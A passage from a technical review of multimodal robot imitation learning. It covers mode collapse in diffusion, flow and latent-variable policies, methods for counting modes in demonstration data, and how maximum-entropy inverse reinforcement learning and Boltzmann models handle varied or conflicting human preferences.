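An alternative penalty compares the prior with all the training codes pooled together instead of with each code separately. Left-hand and right-hand codes can then occupy different regions, as long as together they fill the prior. Datres and colleagues found that this created a different problem. In one such policy, codes from the encoder gave valid paths 72% of the time, but codes drawn from the prior did so only 57%, because many fell in regions where the decoder had learned nothing useful. With the standard penalty, the figures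 were 65% and 61%.

#### A sampler that is too smooth

Diffusion and flow policies, which have no latent code to penalise, must turn continuous noise into separate groups of actions. How sharply they can separate the groups depends on the Lipschitz constant *L*, the largest change in the action that a unit change in the noise can cause.

Suppose a policy turns a single noise value, drawn from a standard normal distribution, into a crossing point beside the glass. With the bulky gripper, the acceptable points start at +0.15 and −0.15 metres, so the gap between the routes is 0.30 metres. If the crossing point moves by at most 1 metre per unit of noise, the noise value has to change by at least 0.3 units to get from one route to the other. All the noise values in between lead to a collision.

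If the policy splits the routes evenly, that stretch runs from −0.15 to +0.15, where the normal distribution is densest, and about 12% of runs hit the glass. Either of two changes would reduce this to about 1.2%. The policy can become ten times as steep, which shrinks the stretch to 0.03 units, or the stretch can move to between −2.3 and −2.0, where noise values rarely fall. In the second case, the policy goes left in almost 98% of runs and right in about 1%. A policy that cannot change sharply therefore either hits the glass more often or rarely takes one of the routes.

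Datres and colleagues prove a general version. Count a route as represented if the policy takes it with probability above *τ*, let Δ be the smallest distance between routes, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. The number of represented routes is then at most

1 + ⌊ 2(√(2π) |Φ⁻¹(*τ*)| + 1) / (√(2π) *τ*) × *L*/Δ ⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The number of routes a policy can represent is therefore limited by how steep it is relative to the distance between them. This has a practical consequence, because engineers often stabilise training with techniques that keep networks smooth. Such techniques can push a policy towards mode collapse.

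#### Results on four navigation tasks

Datres and colleagues compared the policies on the four navigation tasks in which ordinary regression never succeeded. One task has two circular routes. Another has two left-or-right decisions in a row, which makes four routes. The other two have sixteen routes each, which lead to different goals in one task and through separate corridors to a single goal in the other. A run succeeded if it avoided the obstacles, ended near a valid goal and was not much shorter than the demonstrated paths.

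| Policy | 2 routes | 4 routes | 16 corridors | 16 goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Latent variable, standard penalty | 96% | 94% | 47% | 48% |
| Latent variable, discrete codes | 57% | 67% | 52% | 52% |
| Flow | 94% | 91% | 44% | 49% |
| Diffusion | 100% | 89% | 41% | 44% |

With sixteen routes, about half or more of the runs failed, but for each of these policies except regression, the successful runs together covered at least 94% of the routes. The main problem was therefore invalid paths between routes, not missing routes. The smoothness measurements fit this explanation. Relative to the distance between routes, the flow policy was several times steeper on the two easier tasks than on the two harder ones. When Datres and colleagues moved gradually from noise that produced one route to noise that produced another, almost none of the intermediate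 noise gave an invalid path on the easier tasks, but around half did on the harder ones.

The discrete-code policy did worst on the easy tasks because its training was unstable and sometimes collapsed completely. Diffusion and flow policies kept nearly all the routes in every task. However, every demonstration in a task shared the same layout, so the policies trained on many valid routes through it, which ordinary robot recordings seldom provide.

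### Diffusion policies that turned a block only one way

Zhang and colleagues found much more severe collapse in Push-T, a standard test in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. They started the block rotated 180 degrees from its target, so turning it clockwise or anticlockwise was equally good. They also paired every demonstration with its mirror image in each training batch, so both directions appeared equally often.

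In one experiment, ten diffusion policies differed only in the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. On average, 97.6% of a policy's 50 runs went in the direction it took most often, and eight of the ten policies never took the other direction. The more common direction varied between seeds, so it did not come from the shape of the task and was not evidence of what the demonstrators preferred.

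#### Where the second direction disappeared

Zhang and colleagues tested whether diffusion itself was at fault by calculating an exact denoiser directly from the demonstrations, without training a network. With the same sampling procedure, this denoiser produced both directions about equally often, so the failure lay in what the network had learned. From 256 samples of starting noise, the exact denoiser's outputs matched 174 different demonstrated action sequences, while the trained policies matched only 2.6 on average from the same noise.

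A simplified case shows what the network has to learn. Place the two routes at −1 and +1, and let the noisy input be *x* = *αa* + *σε*, where *a* is the route, *ε* is standard normal noise and *α*² + *σ*² = 1. The prediction with the least squared error is again a conditional mean, in this case

tanh(*αx* / *σ*²)

When there is a lot of noise, the denoiser's ideal output for most inputs is close to zero, the average of the two routes at +1 and −1. This does no harm at that stage because many denoising steps remain. As the noise decreases, the output curve steepens around zero, so that slightly positive inputs map to +1 and slightly negative ones to −1. A policy that learns too gentle a curve cannot separate the routes before denoising ends.

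Zhang and colleagues measured this directly by moving the noisy input along the line between the two directions, at the noise level where the directions begin to separate, and recording how much the predicted action changed. The exact denoiser's prediction changed by 4.29 and the trained policies' by only 0.24, less than 6% as much. Because the trained policies respond so weakly, nearly all starting noise leads to the same direction, and a slight bias from training is enough to determine which one. This matches the smoothness result from Datres and colleagues, since a policy that barely responds to its noise cannot reach two distant groups of actions.

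Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak response to the way standard training pairs each action sequence with random noise. It matches the same region of noise with clockwise pushes at one moment and anticlockwise pushes at the next. Robot actions have fewer dimensions than images, so the noisy versions of the two directions overlap heavily, and the network has difficulty learning where to separate them.

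#### Matching noise to actions

The remedy changes only how noise samples are paired with action sequences. For each batch, the training program draws as many noise samples as there are action sequences. It then pairs them using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for optimal assignment, to minimize the total distance between actions and noise. Similar actions tend to be paired with similar noise, so clockwise and anticlockwise pushes end up with noise from different regions. Nobody has to label the directions or say how many there are. Because the program only reorders the noise samples, the finished policy can still start from ordinary random noise.

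In Push-T, the matching raised the response from 0.24 to 1.93 and the share of runs in the less common direction from 2.4% to 35%. Over 50 runs, a policy equally likely to choose either direction would, by chance, have about 44% in the less common direction on average. The matching therefore removed most of the collapse but not all of it. The policies did the task as well as before.

The results on six other tasks were similar, but keeping more routes sometimes reduced success:

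| Task | Least used route before | After | Success before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks (2 routes) | 3.3% | 20% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Place bread (2 routes) | 4.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Place shoe (4 routes) | 0% | 16% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Rotate QR code (4 routes) | 0% | 11.1% | 86.7% | 73.3% |
| Humanoid, fruit to plate (2 routes) | 0% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Humanoid, can to bin (2 routes) | 0% | 50% | 100% | 90% |

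In the QR code task, the recovered route succeeded only 40% of the time, which accounts for part of the drop. The simulated tasks in the table used three seeds each, and the two tasks on a physical humanoid robot used only one, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the collapse appeared in all seven tasks.

The timing of the remedy also matters. In Push-T, 65% of runs went in the dominant direction when matching started at training epoch 50, and 77% did when it started at epoch 100. Matching from the start kept the directions about as balanced as starting at epoch 50 but made the policy worse at the task. Zhang and colleagues therefore start matching once the policy performs reasonably well and while it still uses every route.

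### Choosing a route instead of leaving it to chance

A policy can also lose routes after imitation. Engineers often improve a trained policy with reinforcement learning, which rewards success but doesn't reward keeping a second route that is no better than the first. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) addresses this by identifying the routes encoded in a policy's starting noise and controlling them during the extra training. It also cautions against judging variety by the actions alone, because an arm with spare joints can move them in several ways while its hand follows nearly the same path.

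Even a policy that keeps both routes usually picks between them at random, so a user who wants the shaker kept to the left of the glass would get the wrong side in half the runs. Two flow-based methods make the choice controllable by giving each route its own region of starting noise. *Source-Lifted Flow Matching for Intervenable Multimodal Imitation* (2026) uses one network for all the routes and selects between them only through the noise. *MOSS* (2026) takes a similar approach and finds that routes with few demonstrations benefit, because the policy can learn the movements they share with more common routes. Either method lets a user or a planner request the left-hand route, but whoever makes the request must already know that the user wants it.

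## How often does robot data contain several routes for the same situation?

Diffusion and flow policies have largely replaced ordinary regression in robot learning. The usual explanation is that they can represent several routes, whereas regression averages them. *Diffusion-2BC* still gives this reason for driving policies in 2026, using the example of a driver who may turn left or right at an intersection. The explanation works only if the recordings contain different actions for the same situation, and researchers who checked the standard robot benchmarks found surprisingly little sign of that.

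### Twenty-eight benchmarks with the same networks

Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Much Ado About Noising* that earlier comparisons were unfair because the generative policies had newer network designs than the regression policies. They trained both kinds with the same networks on 28 common benchmarks. They turned a flow policy into a regression policy by fixing its noise input and time step at zero.

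The flow policies beat regression by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks. Those tasks demanded high precision. Tool-Hang, for example, involves a tight insertion. Push-T showed no substantial gap, although the robot can go round either side of the block. Pan and colleagues then ran three tests to see whether several routes in the demonstrations could explain the remaining gaps.

In the first test, they held the observation fixed and drew many actions from a trained flow policy. They picked moments that seemed most likely to allow different actions: a Push-T state on the block's axis of symmetry, the start of a kitchen task in which any of several subtasks could come first, and the moment before the insertion in Tool-Hang, where people had paused for different lengths of time. The sampled actions formed a single cluster in each case. In Push-T, all of them went round the same side of the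 block.

In the second test, the robot executed the mean of 64 sampled actions instead of a single sample. If the samples had belonged to separate routes, the mean would have fallen between them and success would have dropped sharply. It barely changed:

| Task | Success with one random sample | Success with the mean of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Kitchen | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Tool-Hang | 0.80 | 0.76 |

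In the third test, Pan and colleagues removed the variation from the data. They recorded new demonstrations from a trained flow policy with its starting noise fixed at zero, so that it always did the same thing in the same state. Flow policies trained on these recordings still succeeded more often than regression, with a success rate of 0.72 against 0.64.

With the original human demonstrations, the figures were 0.78 and 0.58, so the gap shrank from 20 points to 8 with the new recordings. That is a drop of more than half, though Pan and colleagues describe it as a slight narrowing. Different routes hidden in the human data may account for some of the drop. However, the new recordings probably also lacked the pauses and unsteady movements of human ones, so the test cannot show how much the routes contributed. The remaining 8 points have some other cause.

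### An explanation without several routes

Pan and colleagues think the cause is how generative policies compute an action. Training corrects each step of a flow policy separately and adds noise to the unfinished actions, so that later steps learn to fix mistakes made in earlier ones.

To test this idea, they built a policy with only two steps. The first predicts an action from the observation, and the second takes a rough action and predicts a better one. In training, the rough action is 0.9 times the demonstrated action plus 0.1 times random noise. Both steps minimise squared error, and the finished policy uses no randomness, so it gives only one action per observation.

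This policy matched flow in almost every test. On LIBERO-10, a set of long household-style tasks, it succeeded 82.2% of the time, compared with 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for regression. It needed both the noise and the second step, since noise alone did no better than regression and the second step alone did worse.

It is less clear why the combination helps. The policies predicted held-out demonstrations about equally well, but when Pan and colleagues nudged the robot into unfamiliar positions, the flow and two-step policies stayed closer than the others to the range of actions that demonstrators had taken in neighbouring states. Pan and colleagues call this manifold adherence and say they do not know what produces it.

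### What a single cluster can mean

These results are strong evidence that generative policies' success on these benchmarks doesn't come from representing several routes, but weaker evidence about how many routes the demonstrations contain. A policy whose samples form one cluster may have learned from data with one route, or it may have lost the others during training. Zhang and colleagues found that diffusion policies can suppress routes that the demonstrations contain. If a policy has lost all but one route, averaging its samples would also be harmless, because they all follow that route.

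A policy's behaviour can also mislead in the kitchen benchmark, where demonstrators completed the subtasks in many different orders. Pan and colleagues found that regression and flow policies varied the order about equally across 1,000 runs each. Datres and colleagues got a similar result with their own policies, measuring 3.43 bits of entropy in the completed sequences for regression and 3.08 for flow.

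A regression policy is deterministic, so this variety must come from differences between situations. The policy may start with one subtask when the arm is in one position and with another when the arm is slightly to the side. Over a day, an observer would see many routes, even though the policy has only one for each situation.

A trained policy therefore cannot settle what its demonstrators did. That takes a measurement on the recordings themselves.

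### Counting modes in the recordings

Datres and colleagues estimate the number of modes in four steps:

1. Pick a state from one demonstration and find similar states in the others, taking at most one from each.
2. Take the next 10 or 30 recorded actions from each of these states, and compress every sequence to two numbers that preserve as much of the variation as possible.
3. Fit a mixture of Gaussians to the states and compressed actions together, and calculate from it the distribution of actions at exactly the chosen state.
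4. Count the separate peaks of this distribution, ignoring any that hold less than 2.5% of the probability.

The third step prevents false positives. Two people in slightly different positions will move slightly differently even if they follow the same route, and an estimator that clustered their actions directly could count that difference as a choice between routes.

Datres and colleagues first tried the method on their four artificial navigation tasks, which have 2, 4, 16 and 16 routes. It found 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92. They then applied it to 1,000 states from each of several robot datasets:

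| Dataset | Average modes, next 10 actions | Average modes, next 30 actions |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Meta-World | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Push-T | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| BlockPush | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| Kitchen | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| Tissue grasping (physical robot) | 1.47 | 2.27 |

Researchers had used several of these simulated datasets to test whether policies can represent multiple modes, but the estimator finds only one mode almost everywhere in them. Regression also performs well on them. In BlockPush, where the robot has to push two blocks to their targets, regression reached 1.99 goals out of 2, while the best flow policy reached 1.61. Flow did better in Push-T.

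These estimates are averages, so they can obscure a few states with a real choice among many without one. If 7% of the states in Push-T had two modes and the rest had one, the average would be 1.07. The method also needs similar states to compare. When Datres and colleagues narrowed their definition of "similar", the kitchen estimate fell to exactly 1.00. A kitchen state consists of 30 numbers, so few recorded states are close to each other, and a count of one may only mean that there was little to compare. Sparse data can cause both the estimator and the policy to miss a second route.

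#### Two safe places to grasp

The tissue-grasping data has about two modes because Datres and colleagues designed the task that way. A surgical robot had to grasp a piece of bowel in a model abdomen without gripping a sensitive area, such as a tumour. It could grasp safely on either side of that area, and the 90 demonstrations included 45 for each side.

Each trained policy then made 20 attempts. The regression policy gripped the sensitive area all 20 times. A flow policy used both sides and succeeded 19 times. A latent-variable policy that had collapsed to using only one side still succeeded 17 times.

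Pan and colleagues' results are consistent with regression's failure here. In a small artificial example with two behaviours at the same state, they also found that flow learned both, while regression learned something in between.

### Why recordings rarely show a choice

Even when demonstrators split evenly between two routes, most of each recording involves no choice between them. Suppose each run of the pepper shaker past the glass has 60 recorded moments, and people commit to a side within the first five. In those five, similar observations lead to movements both to the left and to the right. In the other 55, the observation shows which side the arm is on, and nearly everyone on that side continues the same way. The average number of modes per moment is then (5 × 2 + 55 × 1) / 60, or about 1.08.

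Datres and colleagues likewise suggest that ambiguity may be concentrated at the start and at branching points. Regression may therefore be unsafe even when the average ambiguity is low.

The count also depends on how many future actions the estimator uses. In the tissue data, it rises from 1.47 with 10 actions to 2.27 with 30, probably because the first few movements towards the bowel look similar whichever side the person is heading for.

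Even where routes branch, two recordings seldom contain the same observation. Pan and colleagues point out that the number of recordings needed to cover all combinations of values grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With much less data than that, a demonstrator who picks a side at random looks the same as one who always picks one side at one position and the other side a centimetre away.

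### Asking again from the same observation

One way to tell those two demonstrators apart is to have each of them act again in the same situation. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* proposes collecting data this way and calls the method vine sampling. The demonstrator does the task as usual, but at randomly chosen moments the program prompts them for *k* separate continuations from exactly the same state, resetting the simulator after each one if necessary. It stores all *k* with that one observation, and the demonstrator then carries on with the task.

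The paper first tests the idea on an artificial problem in which every observation has four equally common groups of valid actions. Each dataset contains 1,000 examples, made up of either 1,000 observations with one action each, 100 observations with 10 actions each, or 10 observations with 100 actions each.

The diffusion policies largely memorised their training actions in all three cases. With one recorded action per observation, the policy therefore reproduced a single group of actions, and sampling 100 actions from it instead of 10 revealed hardly any others. With 100 recorded actions per observation, it used all four groups about equally. The demonstrator was the same throughout, so only the recording method determined whether the policy appeared to have more than one option.

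With 100,000 examples, the policy trained on one action per observation caught up, because it began to generalise between neighbouring observations. Repeated querying therefore compensates for sparse data, and robot datasets are usually sparse.

The paper also tests the method on a simulated robot that unloads four boxes from a truck. The same planning program produced two datasets of 370,000 examples, one recorded in the ordinary way and one with ten continuations per chosen state. In one state with four possible grasps, ten samples from the policy trained on the ordinary dataset all approached the same grasp, while ten from the policy trained on the second dataset covered three. This variety helped when the robot could simulate several candidate actions and execute the best, and ten candidates from the second policy gave better results than a hundred from the first.

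Collecting the repeated answers took about 30 times as much computation. Human demonstrators would add another difficulty, because someone who does the same thing ten times in a row may repeat the first answer out of habit or vary it out of boredom. *MARS Policy* (2026) uses a less demanding arrangement on a physical robot, repeating only the starting position. Before each demonstration, the arm moves to a random point and then returns to the same pose, which reduces the influence of the previous run. The arm pushes an orange block to its target in 50 demonstrations and a purple one in another 50.

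### Benchmarks with several routes by design

If ordinary datasets rarely contain several routes for the same situation, researchers who want to study such data have to create it. Jia, Blessing and colleagues (2024) did this in *Towards Diverse Behaviors* with D3IL, a set of simulated tasks with human demonstrations. In one task, the robot can get past six obstacles to a finish line in 24 ways, and the dataset has four demonstrations of each. Other tasks have between 2 and 20 solutions, such as different orders for sorting coloured blocks, with roughly equal numbers of demonstrations for each solution.

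Jia and colleagues score diversity with the behaviour entropy. If *B* is the set of possible behaviours and *π*(*β*) is the share of runs in which the policy shows behaviour *β*, the score is

*H* = −Σ *π*(*β*) log *π*(*β*), with logarithms to base |*B*|

With this logarithm base, the score ranges from 0 for a policy that always does the same thing to 1 for one that uses every behaviour equally often. A 90/10 split between two routes scores 0.47.

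This score has the same problem that appeared in the kitchen. A policy that always goes left when the glass is slightly to the right, and right when it is slightly to the left, could score 1 even though it always takes the same route from a given starting state. Jia and colleagues therefore also define a conditional version, on which this policy scores 0. It calculates the entropy separately for repeated runs from each starting state and then averages the results.

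Their results for a task with two blocks and two target zones, which has four solutions, show how loosely diversity and success are connected:

| Policy | Success | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic transformer | 86% | 0 |
| Latent variable (ACT) | 95% | 0.07 |
| Behavior Transformer | 72% | 0.79 |
| Diffusion, predicting action sequences | 92% | 0.86 |

The most successful policy in the table has almost no diversity, and one of the most diverse is the least successful. On the obstacle task, the deterministic transformer succeeded 83% of the time, with a standard deviation of 41 points over six training runs. Those figures are consistent with five runs that always succeeded and one that always failed. Although the demonstrations contained 24 routes, most of the deterministic policies seem to have settled on a valid one, perhaps because they could correct their course as they moved.

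#### When a high score is misleading

Entropy is highest for an even split, whether or not the demonstrators split evenly. *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (2025) objects to this because people usually favour some behaviours over others. If 80% of demonstrators go left, a policy that copies their split scores 0.72, while one that goes left half the time scores 1, the maximum. The paper instead adds up the absolute differences between the policy's shares and the demonstrators' shares, which gives 0 for the first policy and 0.6 for the second.

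Random failure can also look like diversity. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) reports that an ordinary policy had competitive entropy on the third block of D3IL's stacking task, possibly because its actions there were close to random. Datres and colleagues avoid this problem in their navigation tasks by counting only successful runs.

Other researchers measure the diversity of a dataset before training a policy on it. *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (Sirigiri, de Lara and Agia, 2026) improved success by selecting demonstrations that differed from one another. *Geometric Entropy* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that success rises and then falls as the shapes of the demonstrated paths become more varied. These findings are compatible if variety helps a policy handle new situations until it makes the demonstrated strategy ambiguous. But both measures describe how much the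 recordings vary, not how many routes they contain.

### What a success rate says about preferences

A very low success rate can show that a policy is averaging routes, as it did when the surgical robot gripped the sensitive area 20 times out of 20. But a high success rate is little evidence of which routes a policy uses. In the same experiment, two latent-variable policies each succeeded 17 times out of 20, although one had collapsed to a single side and the other used both, with an entropy that corresponds to a 70/30 split.

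Success rates are even less informative about what the demonstrators wanted, because they reflect only the differences that matter under the engineer's definition of success. If the shaker only has to reach its goal without touching the glass, passing 8 centimetres away and passing 25 centimetres away both count as successes, although the careful person would object to passing at 8.

The balanced datasets do not fill this gap either. Jia and colleagues wanted roughly equal numbers of every solution, and Datres and colleagues collected 45 grasps on each side. The researchers set those proportions, so they cannot show which solution the demonstrators would have chosen for themselves.

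## Do two routes mean two preferences?

Unless a dataset is purpose-built, nobody decides in advance how many people will go past the glass on each side. If half go left and half go right, there are at least four possible reasons, and the machine should learn something different in each case.

### Four reasons for varied demonstrations

People may be indifferent between the two routes. Kretzschmar and colleagues note that pedestrians' paths vary even when they walk through the same situation repeatedly. If a person is indifferent, the machine should learn one reward function that scores both routes equally, and it can use whichever is convenient. Having one person repeat the same scene can reveal indifference. Someone who picks a route at random each time has only about a 6% chance of going the same way five runs in a row.

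Another possibility is that different people want different things. Each person then tends to repeat the same choice, and the routes vary only between people. The machine needs an algorithm that can learn a separate reward function for each group. Making the left-hand route longer helps to confirm this explanation, because the extra distance a person accepts to stay on the left shows how much the side matters to them. Someone who went left only out of habit is more likely to switch.

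People may also respond to something that the machine does not record, such as an open laptop on the right. Over many scenes, one person then uses both sides, as an indifferent person would. But that person chooses the same side each time the scene is exactly the same, and changes sides when someone moves the laptop. The machine should learn one reward function with an added feature for the laptop.

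Finally, the variation may come from habit, error or lack of skill. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, says demonstrations can be poor because remote control is difficult, robots have many joints, and people have cognitive limits. Some errors are systematic, so averaging more demonstrations would not remove them. *Human irrationality* (2021), for example, models people who are short-sighted or averse to losses. The machine should learn what the person was trying to do and leave out the error, although estimating a demonstrator's skill is a separate problem.

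Practice should reduce variation that comes from lack of skill. An engineer can also ask people to compare recordings, the kind of feedback that Bıyık recommends using instead of demonstrations or alongside them. Someone who steered the arm past the glass 8 centimetres away but prefers a recording where it passes 25 centimetres away probably had trouble with the controls.

A dataset with one demonstration per person in a single scene cannot separate these explanations, because all four can produce the same even split.

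### Matching the average features

The standard way to learn one reward function from varied behaviour is maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It builds on feature matching, Abbeel and Ng's idea that the learner's behaviour should have the same average features as the demonstrations.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this is enough when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Let *f*(*x*) be the list of features of a path *x*, and let *θ* be the list of weights, so that the reward is *θ* · *f*(*x*). Then

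average reward = *θ* · (average of *f*(*x*))

If reward is a weighted sum of features, two behaviours with the same average features earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are. A learner that matches the demonstrators' average features can therefore do as well as they do, even if it is wrong about what they want.

However, many behaviours have the same average features. If the demonstrators keep 25 centimetres from the glass on average, a learner could match that average by always keeping 25, or by keeping 8 half the time and 42 the other half. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution over paths with the highest entropy, which is the most even one that still matches. They argue that any other choice would favour some paths over others without any basis in the features.

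This choice determines the form of the distribution. The learner has to maximise the entropy

−Σ *p*(*x*) ln *p*(*x*)

subject to two constraints: the probabilities *p*(*x*) sum to 1, and the average features Σ *p*(*x*) *f*(*x*) equal the demonstrated average *f̄*. The usual method is to add each constraint to the objective with a multiplier, *α* for the first and *θ* for the second:

−Σ *p*(*x*) ln *p*(*x*) + *α*(Σ *p*(*x*) − 1) + *θ* · (Σ *p*(*x*) *f*(*x*) − *f̄*)

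At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each *p*(*x*) is zero:

−ln *p*(*x*) − 1 + *α* + *θ* · *f*(*x*) = 0

Solving for *p*(*x*) gives

*p*(*x*) = exp(*θ* · *f*(*x*)) / *Z*

where *Z* is the sum of exp(*θ* · *f*(*x*)) over all the available paths. The multipliers *θ* entered the calculation only to enforce feature matching, but they play the role of reward weights. Paths with equal rewards get equal probabilities, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7.

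To find the weights, the algorithm compares the average features of the demonstrations with those of its own distribution. It raises a feature's weight if the distribution's average for that feature is too low and lowers it if the average is too high, until the averages match. These weights also make the demonstrations most probable under this formula.

The derivation assumes that actions have predictable outcomes. When they don't, Gleave and Toyer recommend measuring only the randomness in the person's choices, which they call causal entropy. Ordinary entropy would also count the randomness of the outcomes and so favour risky actions.

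The Boltzmann model assumes that people choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives another derivation of the model, starting from a person who settles for an average reward slightly below the best possible. The highest-entropy distribution that achieves this average has the same exponential form, with the reward multiplied by a number *β* that is smaller when the person accepts a lower average. Someone with a large *β* nearly always picks the best option, while someone with *β* = 0 picks at random.

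We cannot infer *β* and the scale of the reward separately from people's choices, because only their product affects the choice probabilities (Pitis, 2026, *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*). A small learned weight on distance may therefore mean that people care little about the glass, or that they care but choose erratically.

### One reward for both sides of the glass

The careful person from the first example scores both wide paths at −64 and both close paths at −86. With *β* = 0.1, the 22-point difference makes each wide path e^2.2, or about 9, times as likely as each close one, so the model gives 45% to each wide path and 5% to each close one. With a single reward function, the model predicts that the person will go left half the time and right half the time, with no tendency to steer between the two.

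Maximum-entropy IRL also averages, but over features instead of positions. Both wide paths keep 25 centimetres from the glass, so their average distance is also 25 centimetres.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, recorded over 12 weeks. They learned one set of weights for 22 features, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They then predicted the routes of 7,403 other trips from their starting points and destinations. On average, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for a model based on expected travel time.

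Ziebart and colleagues call the result the drivers' "collective utility function". It predicts the routes of a varied group fairly well, but the drivers may still have wanted different things. Only 53% of the predictions matched at least 90% of the actual route. The larger mismatches in the rest could reflect different preferences, traffic that the map doesn't record, or mistakes.

### Pedestrians who pass on either side

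Kretzschmar and colleagues extended the method to people who have to avoid each other as they walk. Their model has two stages. It first chooses a homotopy class *ψ*, such as passing on the left, and then a detailed path *x* within that class:

- *P*(*ψ*) ∝ exp(−*θ*ₕ · *f*ₕ(*ψ*))
- *p*(*x* | *ψ*) ∝ exp(−*θ* · *f*(*x*))

The signs are negative because these features measure costs, such as time, acceleration and closeness to others. The probability of the whole path is the product of the two stages. The features *f*ₕ record the passing side, whether someone walks through the middle of a group, and the cost of the best path in the class. Since every class shares the weights *θ*, the model can represent several routes without assigning different preferences to them.

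To fit the weights, the learner estimates the average features under its current model by sampling paths. A sampler that changes a path gradually would rarely move from one class to another, because the paths in between involve collisions or near misses. Kretzschmar and colleagues therefore sample each class separately. An earlier method by Kuderer and colleagues represented each class by only its most likely path. This underestimated the feature values of real, imperfect walking and led the model to favour very unlikely classes.

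The model was tested on two sets of recordings. In the first, four people had to read and memorise newspaper articles posted around a room and walk to the next article at a signal, which produced 81 encounters in an hour. The second contained 71 encounters from 12 minutes at a hotel entrance. The model predicted people's positions more accurately than the three methods it was compared with.

They also asked ten people to watch 40 animated encounters each and judge whether the movements were human. The animations came in equal numbers from the recordings and from three models:

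| Source of the movements | Judged human |
|---|---|
| Recorded pedestrians | 79% |
| Kretzschmar and colleagues' model | 68% |
| Kuderer and colleagues' model | 40% |
| Social forces, a model of attraction and repulsion | 35% |

This is good evidence that one shared set of weights can generate natural-looking variety, although it comes from only ten judges. It doesn't show what each pedestrian preferred. If half the pedestrians insisted on passing on the left and the other half on the right, the passing-side feature would have about the same average as if everyone were indifferent, so the model would learn about the same weight, close to zero.

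Kretzschmar and colleagues found that it worked best in practice for the robot to follow the most likely path in the most likely class instead of reproducing the variety. For a robotic wheelchair, they also let the user express an individual preference, which the shared model lacks, through a joystick. Pushing the joystick to the left penalizes paths that go elsewhere, so the wheelchair can switch to a left-hand route.

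*SHINE* (Martinez-Baselga, de Groot et al., 2024) trains a neural network on recordings of pedestrians to estimate which class a human would choose, and the robot then plans a path in that class. The robot learns what people usually do in a given situation, which is useful in a crowd, but a particular passenger might want to go the other way.

### Two groups that cancel each other out

Feature matching can fail badly when people want opposite things. Suppose the available paths keep 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 metres from the glass and are otherwise equivalent. Half the demonstrators want to stay as close as possible and choose 0.1, while the other half want to stay as far away as possible and choose 0.5, so nobody chooses 0.3.

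The average distance in the demonstrations is 0.3 metres. With distance *d* as the only feature and *w* as its weight, the model gives each path a probability proportional to exp(*wd*). A positive *w* raises the average distance above 0.3 and a negative one lowers it, so only *w* = 0 matches the demonstrations. All three paths then have a probability of one third:

| Distance from the glass | Share of demonstrations | Learned probability |
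|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 50% | 33% |
| 0.3 m | 0% | 33% |
| 0.5 m | 50% | 33% |

The learner infers that nobody cares about distance, although everyone does. In a third of its runs, it also takes the path that nobody demonstrated. More demonstrations would not help, since the average would stay at 0.3.

Feature matching still guarantees here that the learner earns the same average reward as the demonstrations taken together. But for someone who wants to stay far from the glass, the learner does only as well as a demonstrator picked at random, who would choose a distance of 0.1 metres half the time.

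An uneven split hides the disagreement differently. If 70% of the demonstrators choose 0.5 metres, the average rises to 0.38 metres and the weight becomes positive, at about 3.2 per metre. The learner then assigns a probability of 55% to the far path, 29% to the middle one and 15% to the near one. It infers that everyone mildly prefers distance and treats the minority's choices as noise.

A more flexible reward can reproduce the choices but still misrepresent the people. Suppose the engineer adds the feature (*d* − 0.3)², which is 0.04 for the near and far paths and 0 for the middle one. With a large positive weight on this feature, the model assigns a probability of almost 50% to each of the near and far paths and almost 0% to the middle one. But this reward describes a person who likes both the near and far paths and dislikes the middle one, which fits neither group.

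The error shows up if something blocks the far path. People who want to stay away from the glass would then choose 0.3 metres, but the learned reward is higher for 0.1. Changing the scene can therefore reveal that a reward function is wrong even when it predicts the original demonstrations almost perfectly.

A related difficulty arises when people compare two options instead of giving demonstrations. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that no algorithm can always recover the average reward of a population with just two kinds of people, even from unlimited comparisons. For example, suppose a population prefers option A to option B 60% of the time. It could consist of two equal groups, one that prefers A 90% of the time and one that prefers it 30% of the time. Under the Boltzmann model, A's average advantage in reward would then be about 0.7. Equal groups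 that prefer A 99.99% and 20.01% of the time would produce the same pooled comparisons, but A's average advantage would be about 3.9. Procaccia and colleagues add that enough different options can make the problem solvable.

### When similar paths count as separate options

The Boltzmann model has another weakness, which can distort the preferences it infers even for one person. It treats every path as a separate option, so its predictions depend on how many similar paths are available. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) imagine two equally good paths, one on the left and one on the right. The model gives each a probability of 50%. If someone adds two more paths on the right that hardly differ from the first, each of the four gets 25%. The predicted chance of going left falls by half, although the left path is as good as before.

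Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, because painting half the buses a different colour should not make people switch from driving to taking the bus. In Pitis's version, a language model chooses among 11 equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The paraphrases together get about 91% of the probability.

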